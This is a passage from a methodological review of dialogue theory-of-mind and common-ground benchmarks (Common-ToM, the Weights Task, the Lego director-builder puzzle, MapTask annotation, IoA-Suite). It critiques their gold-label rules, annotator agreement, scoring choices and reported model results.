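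| 116 | A asks if B is not smoking now | None | Certainly not | No label yet |
| 117 | B replies that B is smoking | Certainly not | Certainly not | Rejected |
| 119 | B talks about smoking heavily during a rough few months | Certainly not | Certainly not | Rejected |

At turn 116, B knows about the smoking and A doesn't, so B's belief is private. After the reply, A shares the belief, and both know they have ruled out the idea that B has quit.

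Nothing B says in this stretch before turn 117 shows that B smokes. The annotators learn it from the reply, then apply the label starting from the question, and in this case even from the small talk before it. Markowska and colleagues explain this with another example, in which A says, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?" and B answers, "No. Not really." They label B's belief "certainly not" starting from the question, because B already believed the proposition was false. They don't mark the proposition as rejected until B has answered, because B knows that A is still waiting to find out.

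Assuming that speakers already held a belief before they stated it is safe when they are talking about their own habits, but riskier for opinions and plans. If A asks whether B is coming for Christmas, B may decide while answering, and the reply then shows only what B believes after deciding.

It also means that nobody listening to the call live could have produced the label. At turn 116, a listener's best answer to whether B smokes would be that they don't know yet. To make the test fair, Soubki and colleagues show the model five utterances after the moment in question as well as five before it. The model therefore has hindsight, which it must keep out of its answers about A, who won't learn that B smokes until the next turn. FANToM requires something similar when the model has read about Linda's dog and Kailey hasn't heard of it.

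### Agreement is high, partly because most labels are the same

The four annotators were trained undergraduates. Their agreement across the belief and common ground labels was 0.70 by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two annotators. Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.87. The three lowest all involve the same annotator, and without that person the range is 0.76 to 0.87.

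These figures overstate how well two people would agree if both started from the recording, because the annotators in this comparison received a ready-made list of propositions. Markowska and colleagues measured agreement on the propositions separately. They paired up the propositions in two annotators' lists and averaged the similarity of the pairs, counting each unmatched proposition as zero. The scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.84.

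Of the 2,590 belief labels in the four calls, 81% are "certain". Of the common ground labels, 78% are "just added" and 7% are "rejected".

With labels this lopsided, a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to raw agreement of about 90%, assuming the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the finished corpus. So they disagreed on roughly one label in ten. Only about one label in five differed from the default, and the disagreements probably cluster there. They would barely affect a model's score on the whole corpus, but they would matter more in a test made up mainly of the unusual cases.

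The imbalance also means that a program could get about 82% of the beliefs right by answering "certain" every time. Markowska and colleagues trained several small language models to predict the labels, and the most accurate, a version of BERT, got 81.8% right. It was poor at spotting disbelief, with an F1 of 23 out of 100 on "certainly not".

Another of their experiments shows that common ground differs little from shared belief in these calls. When they gave Flan-T5 the correct belief labels, it identified rejected propositions with an F1 of 99.5. Without the labels, its F1 was no higher than about 27. A simple rule that marks a proposition as rejected if either speaker is sure it is false scored 98.6.

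Belief labels wouldn't have been enough in the office case, where all three people believed the meeting was at three before it was common ground. On a two-person call, both speakers hear every word, so what they both believe and have talked about is nearly always common ground too. When Flan-T5 was given the correct beliefs, 27 of its 29 remaining mistakes were confusions between "just added" and "already in".

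### Eighteen questions from one proposition

To build Common-ToM, Soubki and colleagues picked out the moment when each proposition first comes up and every later moment when a speaker's label changes. For the smoking example, these are turns 116 and 117. At each moment, they asked whether a speaker believes that the proposition is certainly true, possibly true or certainly not true. They asked each of these at three orders of belief, starting from either speaker, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 questions.

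Propositions that both speakers were certain of and had just added would have supplied about three quarters of the questions. The researchers kept a random tenth of those, which left 7,374 questions in total. No annotator answered them. Rules derive each gold label from the belief and common ground labels, and the published code comes down to this:

1. **First order** (does A believe p?): yes if A's belief label matches the certainty in the question. Being certain also counts as believing that p is possibly true.
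2. **Second order** (does A believe that B believes p?): for "certainly" and "possibly", yes if p is in A's common ground and *A's own* belief matches. For "certainly not", yes if A's common ground has p as rejected and B is sure that p is false.
3. **Third order** (does A believe that B believes that A believes p?): for "certainly" and "possibly", the same as second order. For "certainly not", yes if A is sure that p is false and p is either rejected or has no common ground label yet.

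In every other case the answer is no.

These rules work well once the speakers have settled a matter. After turn 117, A believes that B smokes, B believes that A believes it, and so on. The rules work less well before that point, when the two speakers' beliefs are most likely to differ.

At turn 116, A has just asked the question, so B obviously doesn't believe that A already knows B's answer. But the third-order rule makes "yes" the gold label for whether B believes this, because B is sure that "B is now not smoking" is false and the proposition has no common ground label yet.

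The second-order rule gives a wrong answer in the "life of Reilly" example. Markowska and colleagues infer from the form of A's question that A thinks B may have been having an easy time. B hears the same question and can draw the same conclusion. Yet the rule gives "no" as the answer to whether B believes that A thinks this is possible, because nothing has entered B's common ground.

The rule also has a problem when p is in the common ground but the speakers aren't equally sure of it. If A is certain and B only thinks p possible, the gold label is that A believes B is certain. This attributes A's confidence to B, which is the kind of confusion between two people's beliefs that a theory-of-mind test is supposed to catch.

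The third-order fault affects only 18 of the 7,374 questions, and the mix-up over confidence affects only about 26. But these faults show the limits of deriving higher-order beliefs from labels that record only first-order beliefs and common ground. Markowska and colleagues had warned that this inference might not always work, and planned to have annotators label higher-order beliefs directly.

### How much does the nesting matter?

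Soubki and colleagues list how often each combination of labels occurs, so we can apply their rules to the whole benchmark. In 82% of the questions, both speakers have the same belief and have settled the matter between them, so the correct answer is the same at every order of belief.

By this count, someone who knows what each speaker believes but ignores the nesting would get about 97% of Common-ToM right. When asked whether A believes that B believes p, they would just answer whether B believes p.

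So a good score on the third-order questions is weak evidence that a model can reason about third-order beliefs. The benchmark must be hard mostly because the model has to work out what each speaker believes, and how firmly, from a short piece of a rambling phone call.

Some of it may also come from the wording. Suppose A is certain that B smokes. Does A believe it is *possibly* true that B smokes? The correct answer under the rules is yes, as it would be in logic, but in ordinary English "possibly" suggests doubt, and many people would say no. About one question in seven has this form. A model trained on the benchmark can learn the convention, while one that sees only the question has to guess it. Negative propositions make the questions harder to understand. Even someone who knows exactly what B said needs a moment to work out whether it is certainly not true that B is now not smoking.

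### Results from 2024

Soubki and colleagues trained on three of the calls and tested on the fourth.

| Correct answers (%) | All | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ReCoG | 71.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 63.4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.6 | 63.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
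| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.0 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 53.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.4 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.4 |

Answering "no" to every question would have scored 54.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored barely higher than that, and GPT-4 scored about nine points higher. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores slightly.

ReCoG, the researchers' own system, is based on a version of Flan-T5 with about 250 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-4. It predicts each speaker's belief about a proposition, then uses one set of rules to work out the common ground from those beliefs and another to answer the question. Because ReCoG beat the much larger models, Soubki and colleagues conclude that a language model needs an explicit model of beliefs and common ground to interact naturally.

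That is a lot to rest on this table.

### ReCoG had the answer key's rules

ReCoG answers questions with the same rules that produced the gold labels. If it started from the right beliefs and common ground, it would reproduce the label for what B believes that A believes at turn 116, whether or not that label is right. GPT-4 had to infer what counts as a correct answer, including the convention about "possibly". PDDL-Mind had an advantage like ReCoG's on FANToM, where its rule for hearing nearly matched the access rule.

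ReCoG is also a poor model of common ground. Its rules always give both speakers the same common ground label, so it can't represent the mismatches that Soubki and colleagues chose the individual account to capture. It also treats a proposition as rejected as soon as either speaker disbelieves it. At turn 116 it would therefore mark "B is now not smoking" as rejected for A, who has only just asked. Even with perfect belief labels, it would answer that A already believes B is sure that B is smoking. This has little effect on its score, because only about 11% of the questions concern moments when a proposition has no common ground label for either speaker.

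A year later, Soubki and Rambow (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* by fine-tuning the same version of Flan-T5 to answer the questions directly, without an explicit step for beliefs or any rules. The model averaged 67.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The explicit representation and its rules together therefore added about 3.5 points, some of which could be due to chance.

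Flan-T5 also did better than the fine-tuned Mistral, a model nearly thirty times its size. Half of ReCoG's seven-point lead over Mistral therefore doesn't come from modelling beliefs explicitly.

### One phone call and two students

All the scores come from one conversation, which supplies 2,104 questions. Up to 18 of these are about the same proposition at the same moment, so a model that misunderstands the proposition may get many of them wrong together. The call also differs somewhat from the other three. Before the researchers removed some of the uncontested propositions, 11% of its common ground labels were rejections, compared with 6% in the calls used for training. Testing on each of the four calls in turn would take little extra work and would show how much the ranking depends on which one is used.

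The human score is even less certain. Two graduate students answered 30 questions each, so the 80% is 48 out of 60, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. ReCoG's 71.0% falls inside that range, and GPT-4's 63.4% is slightly below it. As beliefs get more deeply nested, the number of correct human answers goes from 17 to 16 to 15 out of 20, so the apparent decline is one question at each step.

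We also can't tell whether the students' errors were slips or the result of bad gold labels, because no two students answered the same question. By the estimate above, the annotators differed on perhaps a tenth of the labels in the full corpus, and Common-ToM leaves out most of the propositions that nobody would dispute. A careful reader could therefore easily lose several points to doubtful labels alone, and a few more over "possibly".

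The gap between GPT-4 and people in 2024 was probably real, but it is less clear that it was a gap in tracking beliefs. GPT-4 could have lost points on the wording, and the students might have been quicker to guess what the researchers meant.

### More consistent after training, but hardly more accurate

Fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by only 3.4 points, from 60.6% to 64.0%, but it tripled the share of propositions on which the model got every question right, from 20% to 61%. The benefit of training therefore looks small or large depending on the measure.

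Soubki and colleagues see this as a sign that the untrained model reached even its correct answers in an unusual way. Their own human sample was too small to measure consistency, so they cite FANToM, where people were fully consistent more than 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because FANToM's question sets are quite different.

They also looked at whether a model that did well on the first-order questions about a proposition also did well on the nested ones. With fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.90 for second-order questions and from 0.20 to 0.93 for third-order ones. This could mean that Mistral had learned to work out what each speaker believed and use that to answer the nested questions.

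A less interesting explanation is that a model can learn from the training questions to ignore the nesting, because in most of Common-ToM the correct answer is the same at every order. It would then give the same answer at all three orders and be right or wrong on all of them. That would raise the all-correct score and the correlations while leaving accuracy about the same. To tell these explanations apart, we would need Mistral's scores on only the questions whose answer changes with the order, such as those about turn 116.

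### Newer models

Results for current frontier models on Common-ToM are hard to find. Soubki and Rambow tested only small, older models. Besides Flan-T5, they fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2. BERT scored 58.2% and GPT-2 scored 58.1%, only about four points better than always answering "no".

Soubki and Rambow fine-tuned small models as a quick way to check which benchmarks have patterns that a simple program can exploit. On SimpleToM and BigToM, two benchmarks based on short stories, small models got nearly everything right after training, which suggests that those benchmarks are easy or contain giveaways. Common-ToM passed this check. In a survey of 16 benchmarks, Soubki and Rambow also found that every benchmark on which models had outscored people lacked such a check.

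Passing rules out only the easiest shortcuts. A benchmark can also be hard for small models because its wording is confusing or its labels are unreliable, and Common-ToM has some of both problems. GPT-4 scored 63.4% in 2024, and models have improved a lot on FANToM since then. A current model would probably do much better on the phone calls too, especially if the prompt explained that "certain" includes "possible". Running one on the 2,104 test questions would take an afternoon.

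In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) have language models do the annotators' job, writing a running record of what the members of a team believe about their task. They then use language models again to find where that record differs from the correct one. They tried this on six recorded dialogues from an existing corpus. A written record is harder to score than a yes-or-no answer, but it would show whether a model had recorded, one turn too early, that A believes B smokes.

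## Groups solving a physical puzzle: the Weights Task and the Distributed Partial Information Puzzle

The annotators of the telephone calls had only the speakers' words as evidence. People who solve a physical puzzle together reveal more of what they believe, because they also point at things, pick them up and put them down. Researchers can also check the result left on the table at the end.

Two tasks of this kind come from overlapping teams at Colorado State University and Brandeis University. The tasks have three or four participants, who all stay in the same room, so nobody misses part of the conversation as Chloe did. In the Weights Task, everyone sees the same objects but may draw different conclusions from them. In the Distributed Partial Information Puzzle, three of the four people each have a picture that the others can't see.

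### Questions, evidence and facts

In the Weights Task, three people get a balance scale and five colored blocks. They know that the red block weighs 10 grams and have to work out the weights of the blue (10), green (20), purple (30) and yellow (50) blocks. All ten recorded groups succeeded.

Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, built a program to follow what each group had agreed on. It sorts propositions about the blocks into three "banks":

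- **Questions** are matters the group still has to settle. At the start there are 25 of them, one for each block and each possible weight from 10 to 50 grams.
- **Evidence** contains propositions that have some support.
- **Facts** contains propositions that all participants believe.

Propositions move between banks depending on what people say. A statement moves a proposition from questions to evidence, and an acceptance moves it from evidence to facts. A doubt signals disagreement with the evidence, and in a later version of the scheme it also moves a proposition from facts back to evidence.

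A set of rules then determines what follows from the statements the group accepts. Each block starts with five possible weights, and each accepted statement eliminates the weights inconsistent with it. If the group accepts that the yellow block weighs more than 40 grams, only 50 is left, so "yellow = 50" becomes a fact even if nobody has said it.

### "Red equals blue"

In one recording, Participant 3 puts the red block on one side of the scale and the blue block on the other, and says "looks like they're fairly equal." This is a statement, so "red = blue" becomes evidence. Participant 1's reply, "yeah, I suppose," is an acceptance, which makes "red = blue" a fact. The group already knows that red weighs 10 grams, so "blue = 10" also becomes a fact under the rules.

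Participant 3 then says that the red and blue blocks are both 10 grams, and Participant 1 answers, "wait, let's see," which the annotators label as a doubt. Khebour and colleagues explain that nobody has accepted the proposition, so it is still only evidence. But by their rules, "blue = 10" became a fact when Participant 1 accepted that the blocks were equal.

The rules assume that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they have accepted. Participant 1 has agreed, without much enthusiasm, that two blocks roughly balance, but apparently wants to check before giving the second one a weight. The 2024 rules act only on statements and acceptances, so this doubt doesn't remove "blue = 10" from the facts.

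Participant 2 says nothing in this exchange. The fact bank is supposed to contain what all three people believe, yet one statement and one acceptance are enough to add something to it. This is often reasonable because all three are sitting in front of the same scale, which is a good shared basis in Clark's sense. But Participant 2 might be looking elsewhere, as Chloe was when she read her phone, or might be unconvinced and too polite to say so.

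The scheme follows the group account of common ground and keeps a single set of banks for the whole group, so it can't record that one person thinks the green block weighs 20 grams while another thinks it weighs 30. Khebour and colleagues suggest separate banks for each speaker as future work.

*Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) partly does this by giving each participant a list of five numbers, one per block. Each number measures how strongly that person believes the block's correct weight. If Participant 1 starts to doubt that the blue block weighs 10 grams, only Participant 1's number for that block goes down. The list would still not show what Participant 1 thinks the block weighs instead.

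### Annotators often disagreed about what counts as accepting

Two annotators labelled the statements, acceptances and doubts. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.50 and their F1 was 0.54, so only about half of one annotator's labels matched the other's. An expert settled the disagreements to produce the gold labels.

The difficulty seems to lie in judging people's attitudes rather than in following the conversation. Annotators agreed closely on which blocks a speaker meant by words like "they" (kappa 0.88), but it's much harder to say whether "okay" means "I agree" or just "I heard you". The expert chose a single label for each utterance, but another expert might well have chosen differently.

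A few such decisions can matter a lot, because only 271 of the 1,822 utterances have a label. Of these, 195 are statements, 61 are acceptances and 15 are doubts, so each group's facts depend on about six acceptances.

Khebour and colleagues computed the correct contents of the banks by running their rules over the annotators' labels; nobody labelled the common ground directly. The tracker applies those rules to its own guesses, so, like ReCoG on Common-ToM, it uses the same rules as the answer key. If the rules are wrong about "blue = 10", the tracker is marked correct when it makes the same mistake.

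### Measuring the overlap

To score the tracker, Khebour and colleagues compared the propositions in its banks with those in the reference banks. They used the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two sets A and B overlap:

Dice = 2 × (number of items in both) / (items in A + items in B)

Suppose the reference facts are "red = 10", "blue = 10" and "green = 20", and the tracker has those three plus "purple = 40" and "yellow = 50". The Dice coefficient is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two set sizes. The sets share three items and their sizes add up to eight, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. If both sets are empty, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and researchers have to choose a score for that case.

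Averaged over the ten groups, the results were:

| Dice coefficient | Words, tone of voice, gestures and actions | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Evidence | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Facts | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Facts and evidence combined | 0.89 | 0.88 |

This version of the tracker achieved its high combined score with a lot of help from the human annotations, which supplied the proposition behind each utterance. The tracker only had to decide whether the speaker was stating, accepting or doubting that proposition. When it had to extract the proposition from the text, it did poorly on anything complicated. For example, from an utterance about red and blue both being ten, it extracted that red was 20, green was 40 and purple was 10.

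The tracker scored lowest on facts, which is the most informative score about shared belief. It has to recognize acceptances to get the facts right, and it did this poorly. Its classifier had a weighted F1 of 0.61, while a program that called every labelled utterance a statement would get about 0.60. Gestures, actions and tone of voice helped with the facts on average, but the effect varied a lot between groups.

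### TRACE: the same task, live

The 2024 tracker worked on recordings that people had already transcribed and annotated. *TRACE* (VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs entirely live. It transcribes speech, detects the blocks, tracks where people point and look, and replaces words like "that" with the name of the block. It then updates the same three banks. Unlike the earlier tracker, it also has to identify which utterances matter.

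On four of the groups, TRACE's combined score for facts and evidence averaged 0.33, compared with 0.93 for the words-only version of the 2024 tracker. TRACE's score for facts alone was zero in three of the four. In one case, someone said, "okay, I guess this one's 10," and TRACE identified the red block correctly but classified the remark as an acceptance. There was no evidence yet for the group to accept, so "red = 10" did not become a fact.

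VanderHoeven and colleagues then replaced parts of the automatic input with human annotations to see which errors mattered most. The average combined score rose to 0.42 with correct transcripts, 0.43 with correct pointing gestures, and only 0.35 with correct block locations. So a good deal of the error comes from misinterpreting words and actions that the system has perceived correctly.

The zeros are partly due to the scoring method. When the reference bank and TRACE's bank are both empty, VanderHoeven and colleagues score their similarity as zero. Every group starts without agreed facts, so a tracker that correctly lists none gets zero for that period, which lowers its average. A similar effect may explain one group's results in 2024, when the tracker scored 0.985 for evidence and 0 for facts.

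### Three directors and a builder

In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by giving people different information. Three "directors" each have a tablet showing one side of a Lego structure that is three units wide, deep and high. They don't know which side they are looking at. A fourth person, the builder, sees none of the pictures but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The group finishes when all three directors agree that the structure matches their pictures.

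Zhu and colleagues recorded 33 groups and have fully annotated ten. Nine of these took about seven minutes on average. The other, Group 7, took almost 54 minutes and got the structure wrong, so the researchers analysed it separately.

Annotators recorded what people said about the blocks, their gestures and every change to the structure. Two of them also labelled whether each person accepted, doubted or rejected each relation between blocks, such as a green block being on top of a red one. Agreement (kappa) on these labels was 0.809, compared with 0.50 in the Weights Task. The two figures may not be comparable, because a person's attitude to a block can stay the same for many turns, which makes it easier to agree on than whether a particular "okay" is an acceptance.

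### Three axioms and a rule of two

To turn these annotations into common ground, Zhu and colleagues wrote a program based on three axioms:

1. **Seeing is believing.** What people perceive directly updates their beliefs.
2. **Acting is believing.** What people do reveals their intentions.
3. **Saying is believing.** What people say communicates what they believe.

All three can fail. Somebody can look towards the table without noticing a change. A builder who puts down a green block may be following instructions, with no opinion on whether it belongs there. People also say things they may not believe, to try them out.

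As soon as two people accept the same relation, the program records it as common ground and lists who shares it. If one of them expresses doubt, the program removes that person from the list. If anyone rejects the relation, the program deletes it for everyone.

The list of names improves on the single fact bank of the Weights Task because the program can record that Director 1 and the builder agree on something that Director 2 doesn't accept. But it loses this information when somebody objects outright. If Director 3 rejects a placement that Directors 1 and 2 still accept, the program no longer records their agreement.

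Two acceptances also establish only a shared belief. Under the rule, the new meeting time in the office case would wrongly count as common ground for all three people right after the corridor conversation.

The mistake is less likely when everyone at the table hears every word, but it can still happen because the directors' pictures are private. *CRAFT* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the directors and the builder, points out that two directors' views can share a corner of the structure. Both directors may therefore know that the corner block is red before either has mentioned it. If the program counted that private knowledge as acceptance, it would wrongly record the block's color as common ground.

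### The four experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, along with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used the larger GPT-5 when GPT-5-mini left out parts of its answer. The models received the annotations as text and never saw the videos. There were four experiments:

1. The model gets only the builder's actions and has to describe the structure.
2. The model gets the annotated speech, gestures and actions, and again has to describe the structure.
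3. No language model takes part. The program works out the common ground from its axioms, and the researchers check how well this matches the structure.
4. The model gets the same annotations as in the second experiment and has to list the group's common ground. The researchers compare its list with the program's.

The table gives Dice coefficients for the nine successful groups. The first number in each pair is the average over turns, and the second is the coefficient for the final states.

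| Experiment | Llama | Qwen | GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions to structure | 0.219 / 0.049 | 0.276 / 0.107 | 0.382 / 0.159 | – |
| 2. All annotations to structure | 0.118 / 0.471 | 0.139 / 0.668 | 0.029 / 0.250 | – |
| 3. Axioms' common ground to structure | – | – | – | 0.062 / 0.369 |
| 4. Common ground, model against axioms | 0.140 / 0.221 | 0.115 / 0.138 | 0.288 / 0.363 | – |

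The first experiment hardly involves beliefs. The model gets a list of blocks that the builder put down, moved or removed, and has to say what is on the table. A short program should be able to do this almost perfectly. Yet in four of the nine groups, the GPT models' final structure had nothing in common with the real one. This looks more like trouble with coordinates or the answer format than a failure to understand people.

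Adding speech and gestures made every model's turn-by-turn scores worse and its final scores better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra information helps over a whole conversation but adds noise within a single turn. However, the answer format also changed, from filling in a 3 × 3 grid for each director's view in the first experiment to listing relations between blocks in the second. Qwen's jump from 0.107 to 0.668 may come as much from the easier format as from the added speech and gestures.

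The GPT models went from best in the first experiment to worst in the second, where they got none of the structure right for two groups. This is odd, since they are much stronger than a 3B Llama in most respects. Their raw answers are worth checking before concluding anything about how well they track common ground.

### What does a low overlap with the axioms show?

Only the fourth experiment directly tests whether models can tell what the group believes. The best final score is 0.363. Zhu and colleagues conclude that current models have difficulty inferring the contents of common ground when there is a lot of it.

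That conclusion depends on the axioms being right, and the third experiment gives reason to doubt them. The program's common ground had a Dice overlap of only 0.369 with the finished structure, lower than Llama's or Qwen's descriptions of the structure had. Because the Dice coefficient is symmetric, a model that listed the finished structure, block by block, as the group's common ground would have scored about 0.37 against the axioms, close to the GPT models' score of 0.363.

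Zhu and colleagues use both the structure and the axioms as standards, although the two don't match well. If the structure is the right standard, a perfect answer would therefore have looked like a failure. But the structure is a poor guide to what people believe if the axioms are right, and the first three experiments would then need a different reference.

Group 9 shows that the wording of the task matters too. For this group, Qwen's description of the final structure scored 0.903 and the axioms' common ground scored 0.889. Both lists match the structure so closely that they must share most of their items, assuming they are of similar length. But when Qwen had to list the group's common ground, the overlap with the axioms was 0.182, so it evidently answered this question very differently from the one about the structure. It may have misidentified what the group believed, or it may have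 used different criteria for what belongs on such a list.

For Group 7, which failed the puzzle, Qwen and the GPT models matched the axioms perfectly, with a Dice coefficient of 1.000. Zhu and colleagues explain that the group was so confused that it had little common ground, so the models correctly returned small or even empty sets. But whenever the reference is empty, a program that always returns an empty list would also get a perfect score, whereas TRACE's scoring would give it zero.

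The explanation doesn't quite fit the other results either. The axioms' common ground for Group 7 overlapped the final structure by 0.226, so it can't have been empty at the end. Either the models found the same few beliefs as the program, which would be surprising given their scores elsewhere, or the sets were handled differently in the two experiments.

The annotators labelled what each person accepted, doubted and rejected, and they agreed well with each other. Researchers could test a model more directly than the four experiments do by asking it, for example, whether Director 2 accepts that the green block belongs on the red one, and comparing its answer with the human label.

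### Is the structure a fair stand-in for belief?

Zhu and colleagues treat the structure on the table as "observable ground truth" for the group's common ground. This is appealing because annotators agree about where the blocks are (kappa 0.893) and don't have to guess what anyone is thinking. By the end, the group has also discussed most of the placements, and all three directors have approved the result.

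But "the green block is on the red one" can mean either that the green block is there now, which everyone can see, or that it belongs there, which the directors are trying to establish. The structure is strong evidence of what people believe about where the block is, but much weaker evidence of what they believe about where it belongs. Even at the end, each director can vouch only for the side shown in their own picture.

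While the group is still building, what they have agreed on can easily differ from what the builder has built. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a moment when Director 3 tells the builder that the bottom block is green. The builder takes a red block off the structure to correct the one underneath, but nobody has said that the red block was in the wrong place. Agreement and structure also differ whenever directors agree on a block that the builder hasn't placed yet. This may be one reason why the axioms matched the structure so much worse turn by turn than at the end.

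Group 7 in the same dataset is a counterexample. It had a structure in front of it but, by Zhu and colleagues' own account, little common ground.

People can also reach the right result without understanding each other. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI models play a game in which each player has three pictures and must work out, by talking, which of them the other player also has. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18 over three rounds, not far behind people's 16.6.

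Some of GPT-4.1's success came from copying. In about a third of the rounds, the correct answers for both players were the same, for instance "common, different, common". GPT-4.1 scored more than a point higher in these rounds than in the others, while people's scores barely changed. When the researchers told it not to reveal its guesses, the difference fell to about a quarter of a point. This game has two players, and the directors in the Lego task can't copy each other's pictures, but a builder there can follow instructions exactly without knowing why any block goes where it does.

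### Models as annotators

Annotating beliefs by hand is slow, so researchers have started using language models for it. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a GPT model to read a Weights Task dialogue and extract only what all the participants believe about the blocks. Its answer is then used as part of an evaluation of other models. Relying on a model for this task is risky. In earlier results that VanderHoeven and colleagues quote, GPT-4o's list of facts overlapped the human-based reference by an average of 0.49 on four groups, even though people had already marked the acceptances for it.

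Models may do better on a narrower question. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used GPT-5 to annotate MapTask, a corpus of 128 dialogues between two speakers. One speaker describes a route and the other draws it, but their maps differ slightly. For each mention of a landmark, GPT-5 recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which the listener understood. In one example, the first speaker's map has two parked vans and the second speaker's has one. They both talk about "the parked van" and seem to agree, but they mean different vans. Human checkers reviewed three dialogues and found GPT-5's labels highly accurate.

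GPT-5 could see both maps, so it might have overlooked what each speaker didn't know. In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) tested this on 200 of the landmark mentions. Three models, including GPT-5, did far better when they saw only the first speaker's map than when they saw both. The researchers conclude that giving a model the right perspective matters more than giving it every perspective.

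Unfortunately, the question changed with the number of maps. With both maps, the models had to say whether the two people meant the same landmark, but with one map they only had to say whether the phrase was ambiguous on that map, which they could answer by counting vans.

A second test changed the question less. The researchers had a model work out what each speaker meant from that speaker's map alone, and flagged a misunderstanding if the answers differed. This caught all 13 misunderstandings that the speakers later cleared up. With both maps, GPT-5 caught 12 and Google's Gemma 4 caught 5, so using one map at a time helped the smaller model a lot and GPT-5 very little. The score ignores false alarms, so a program that flagged every mention would also have caught all 13.

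Kowalyshyn and Scheutz set a much broader task. Their six dialogues, again between two speakers, come from a search exercise in which a director with a partly wrong map guides a searcher through a building over an audio link. After each of the 1,142 utterances, the annotator has to update both people's beliefs, goals and commitments, what each thinks the other believes, and what they believe in common.

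Three models and a pair of people did this from the transcripts. The reference came from another round of human annotation, this time with video from the searcher's headcam. A language model judge then listed the differences between each record and the reference. "Unsupported" in the table means the reference neither confirms nor contradicts the entry.

| Differences found by the judge | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People without video |
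|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Omissions | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |
| Confirmed in the first dialogue | 155 of 177 | 383 of 528 | 147 of 186 | 98 of 187 |

Each model judged its own record, and Claude judged the people's. By the resulting totals, o3-mini and Gemma made better records than people did. Because the judges differed, Claude's high total may mean either that it made more mistakes or that it judged more strictly.

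The last row suggests that the ranking is wrong. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' findings for the first dialogue by hand and confirmed only about half of the differences Claude had found in the people's record, compared with 88% of those o3-mini had found in its own. If only confirmed differences are counted, people made the fewest mistakes in that dialogue, with 98, followed by Gemma with 147 and o3-mini with 155. This count still leaves out any mistakes the judges missed. Using the same judge for all four records would be a simple improvement.

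The models' most distinctive fault was adding beliefs and goals that the reference didn't support. In one case, the director asks whether there is a door straight ahead, and o3-mini records that the director's goal is to confirm features of the building to navigate. The judge counted this as unsupported because the reference had no such goal, though it is a fairly sensible reading of the question.

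The video has the same weakness as the Lego structure, because it shows where the searcher is, not where the searcher thinks they are. In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's example, the video shows the searcher in room 3, so the reference lists "room 3" as one of the searcher's beliefs. If the searcher had miscounted the doors and thought it was room 2, a model that wrote "room 2" would be right about the belief, but the judge would mark it as an error.

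## Agreement that hides private disagreement: IoA-Suite and MeetingToM

GPT-5 could detect that two people meant different parked vans because it had both of their maps, but most conversations don't come with such a record. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a software team. A technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees and spends the next week learning PyTorch, but the lead meant Lua-Torch, an old machine learning library that the client still uses.

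The lead and the engineer both heard every word, so the access rule would assign them the same belief. An annotator would also find nothing to mark, because the transcript contains no doubt, contradiction or correction. In Clark's terms, the instruction fails as a shared basis because it indicates one thing to the lead and another to the engineer.

Liu and colleagues therefore get the evidence from the participants. A language model reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions about what the group agreed, and each participant answers alone. Different answers from two participants count as evidence of a disagreement. For the Torch conversation, a good question would be which library the engineer should study, with Lua-Torch and PyTorch among the options.

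Let cᵢ(x) be what participant i would do about issue x after the conversation. The hidden disagreements are then the set

M = {x : cᵢ(x) ≠ cⱼ(x) for some participants i and j}

Here x is what to study, c(lead) is "Lua-Torch" and c(engineer) is "PyTorch". To write the question, the model only has to identify x as a possible member of M. It doesn't have to determine which of the two people means PyTorch. FANToM's questions, by contrast, name a person and a fact, and the model has to state what that person believes.

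### Planting the disagreements

Liu and colleagues built the IoA-Suite benchmark on this idea. It has 1,200 dialogues for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing. Each dialogue has only two participants, because the researchers didn't trust current models to write longer group conversations with consistent hidden disagreements.

GPT-5.4 first uses the title and abstract of a real publication to invent two people and a work meeting. Each person gets a public profile, a private agenda and some assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. The model also adds two to four disagreements, at least one of which is about the meaning of a term, as with Torch.

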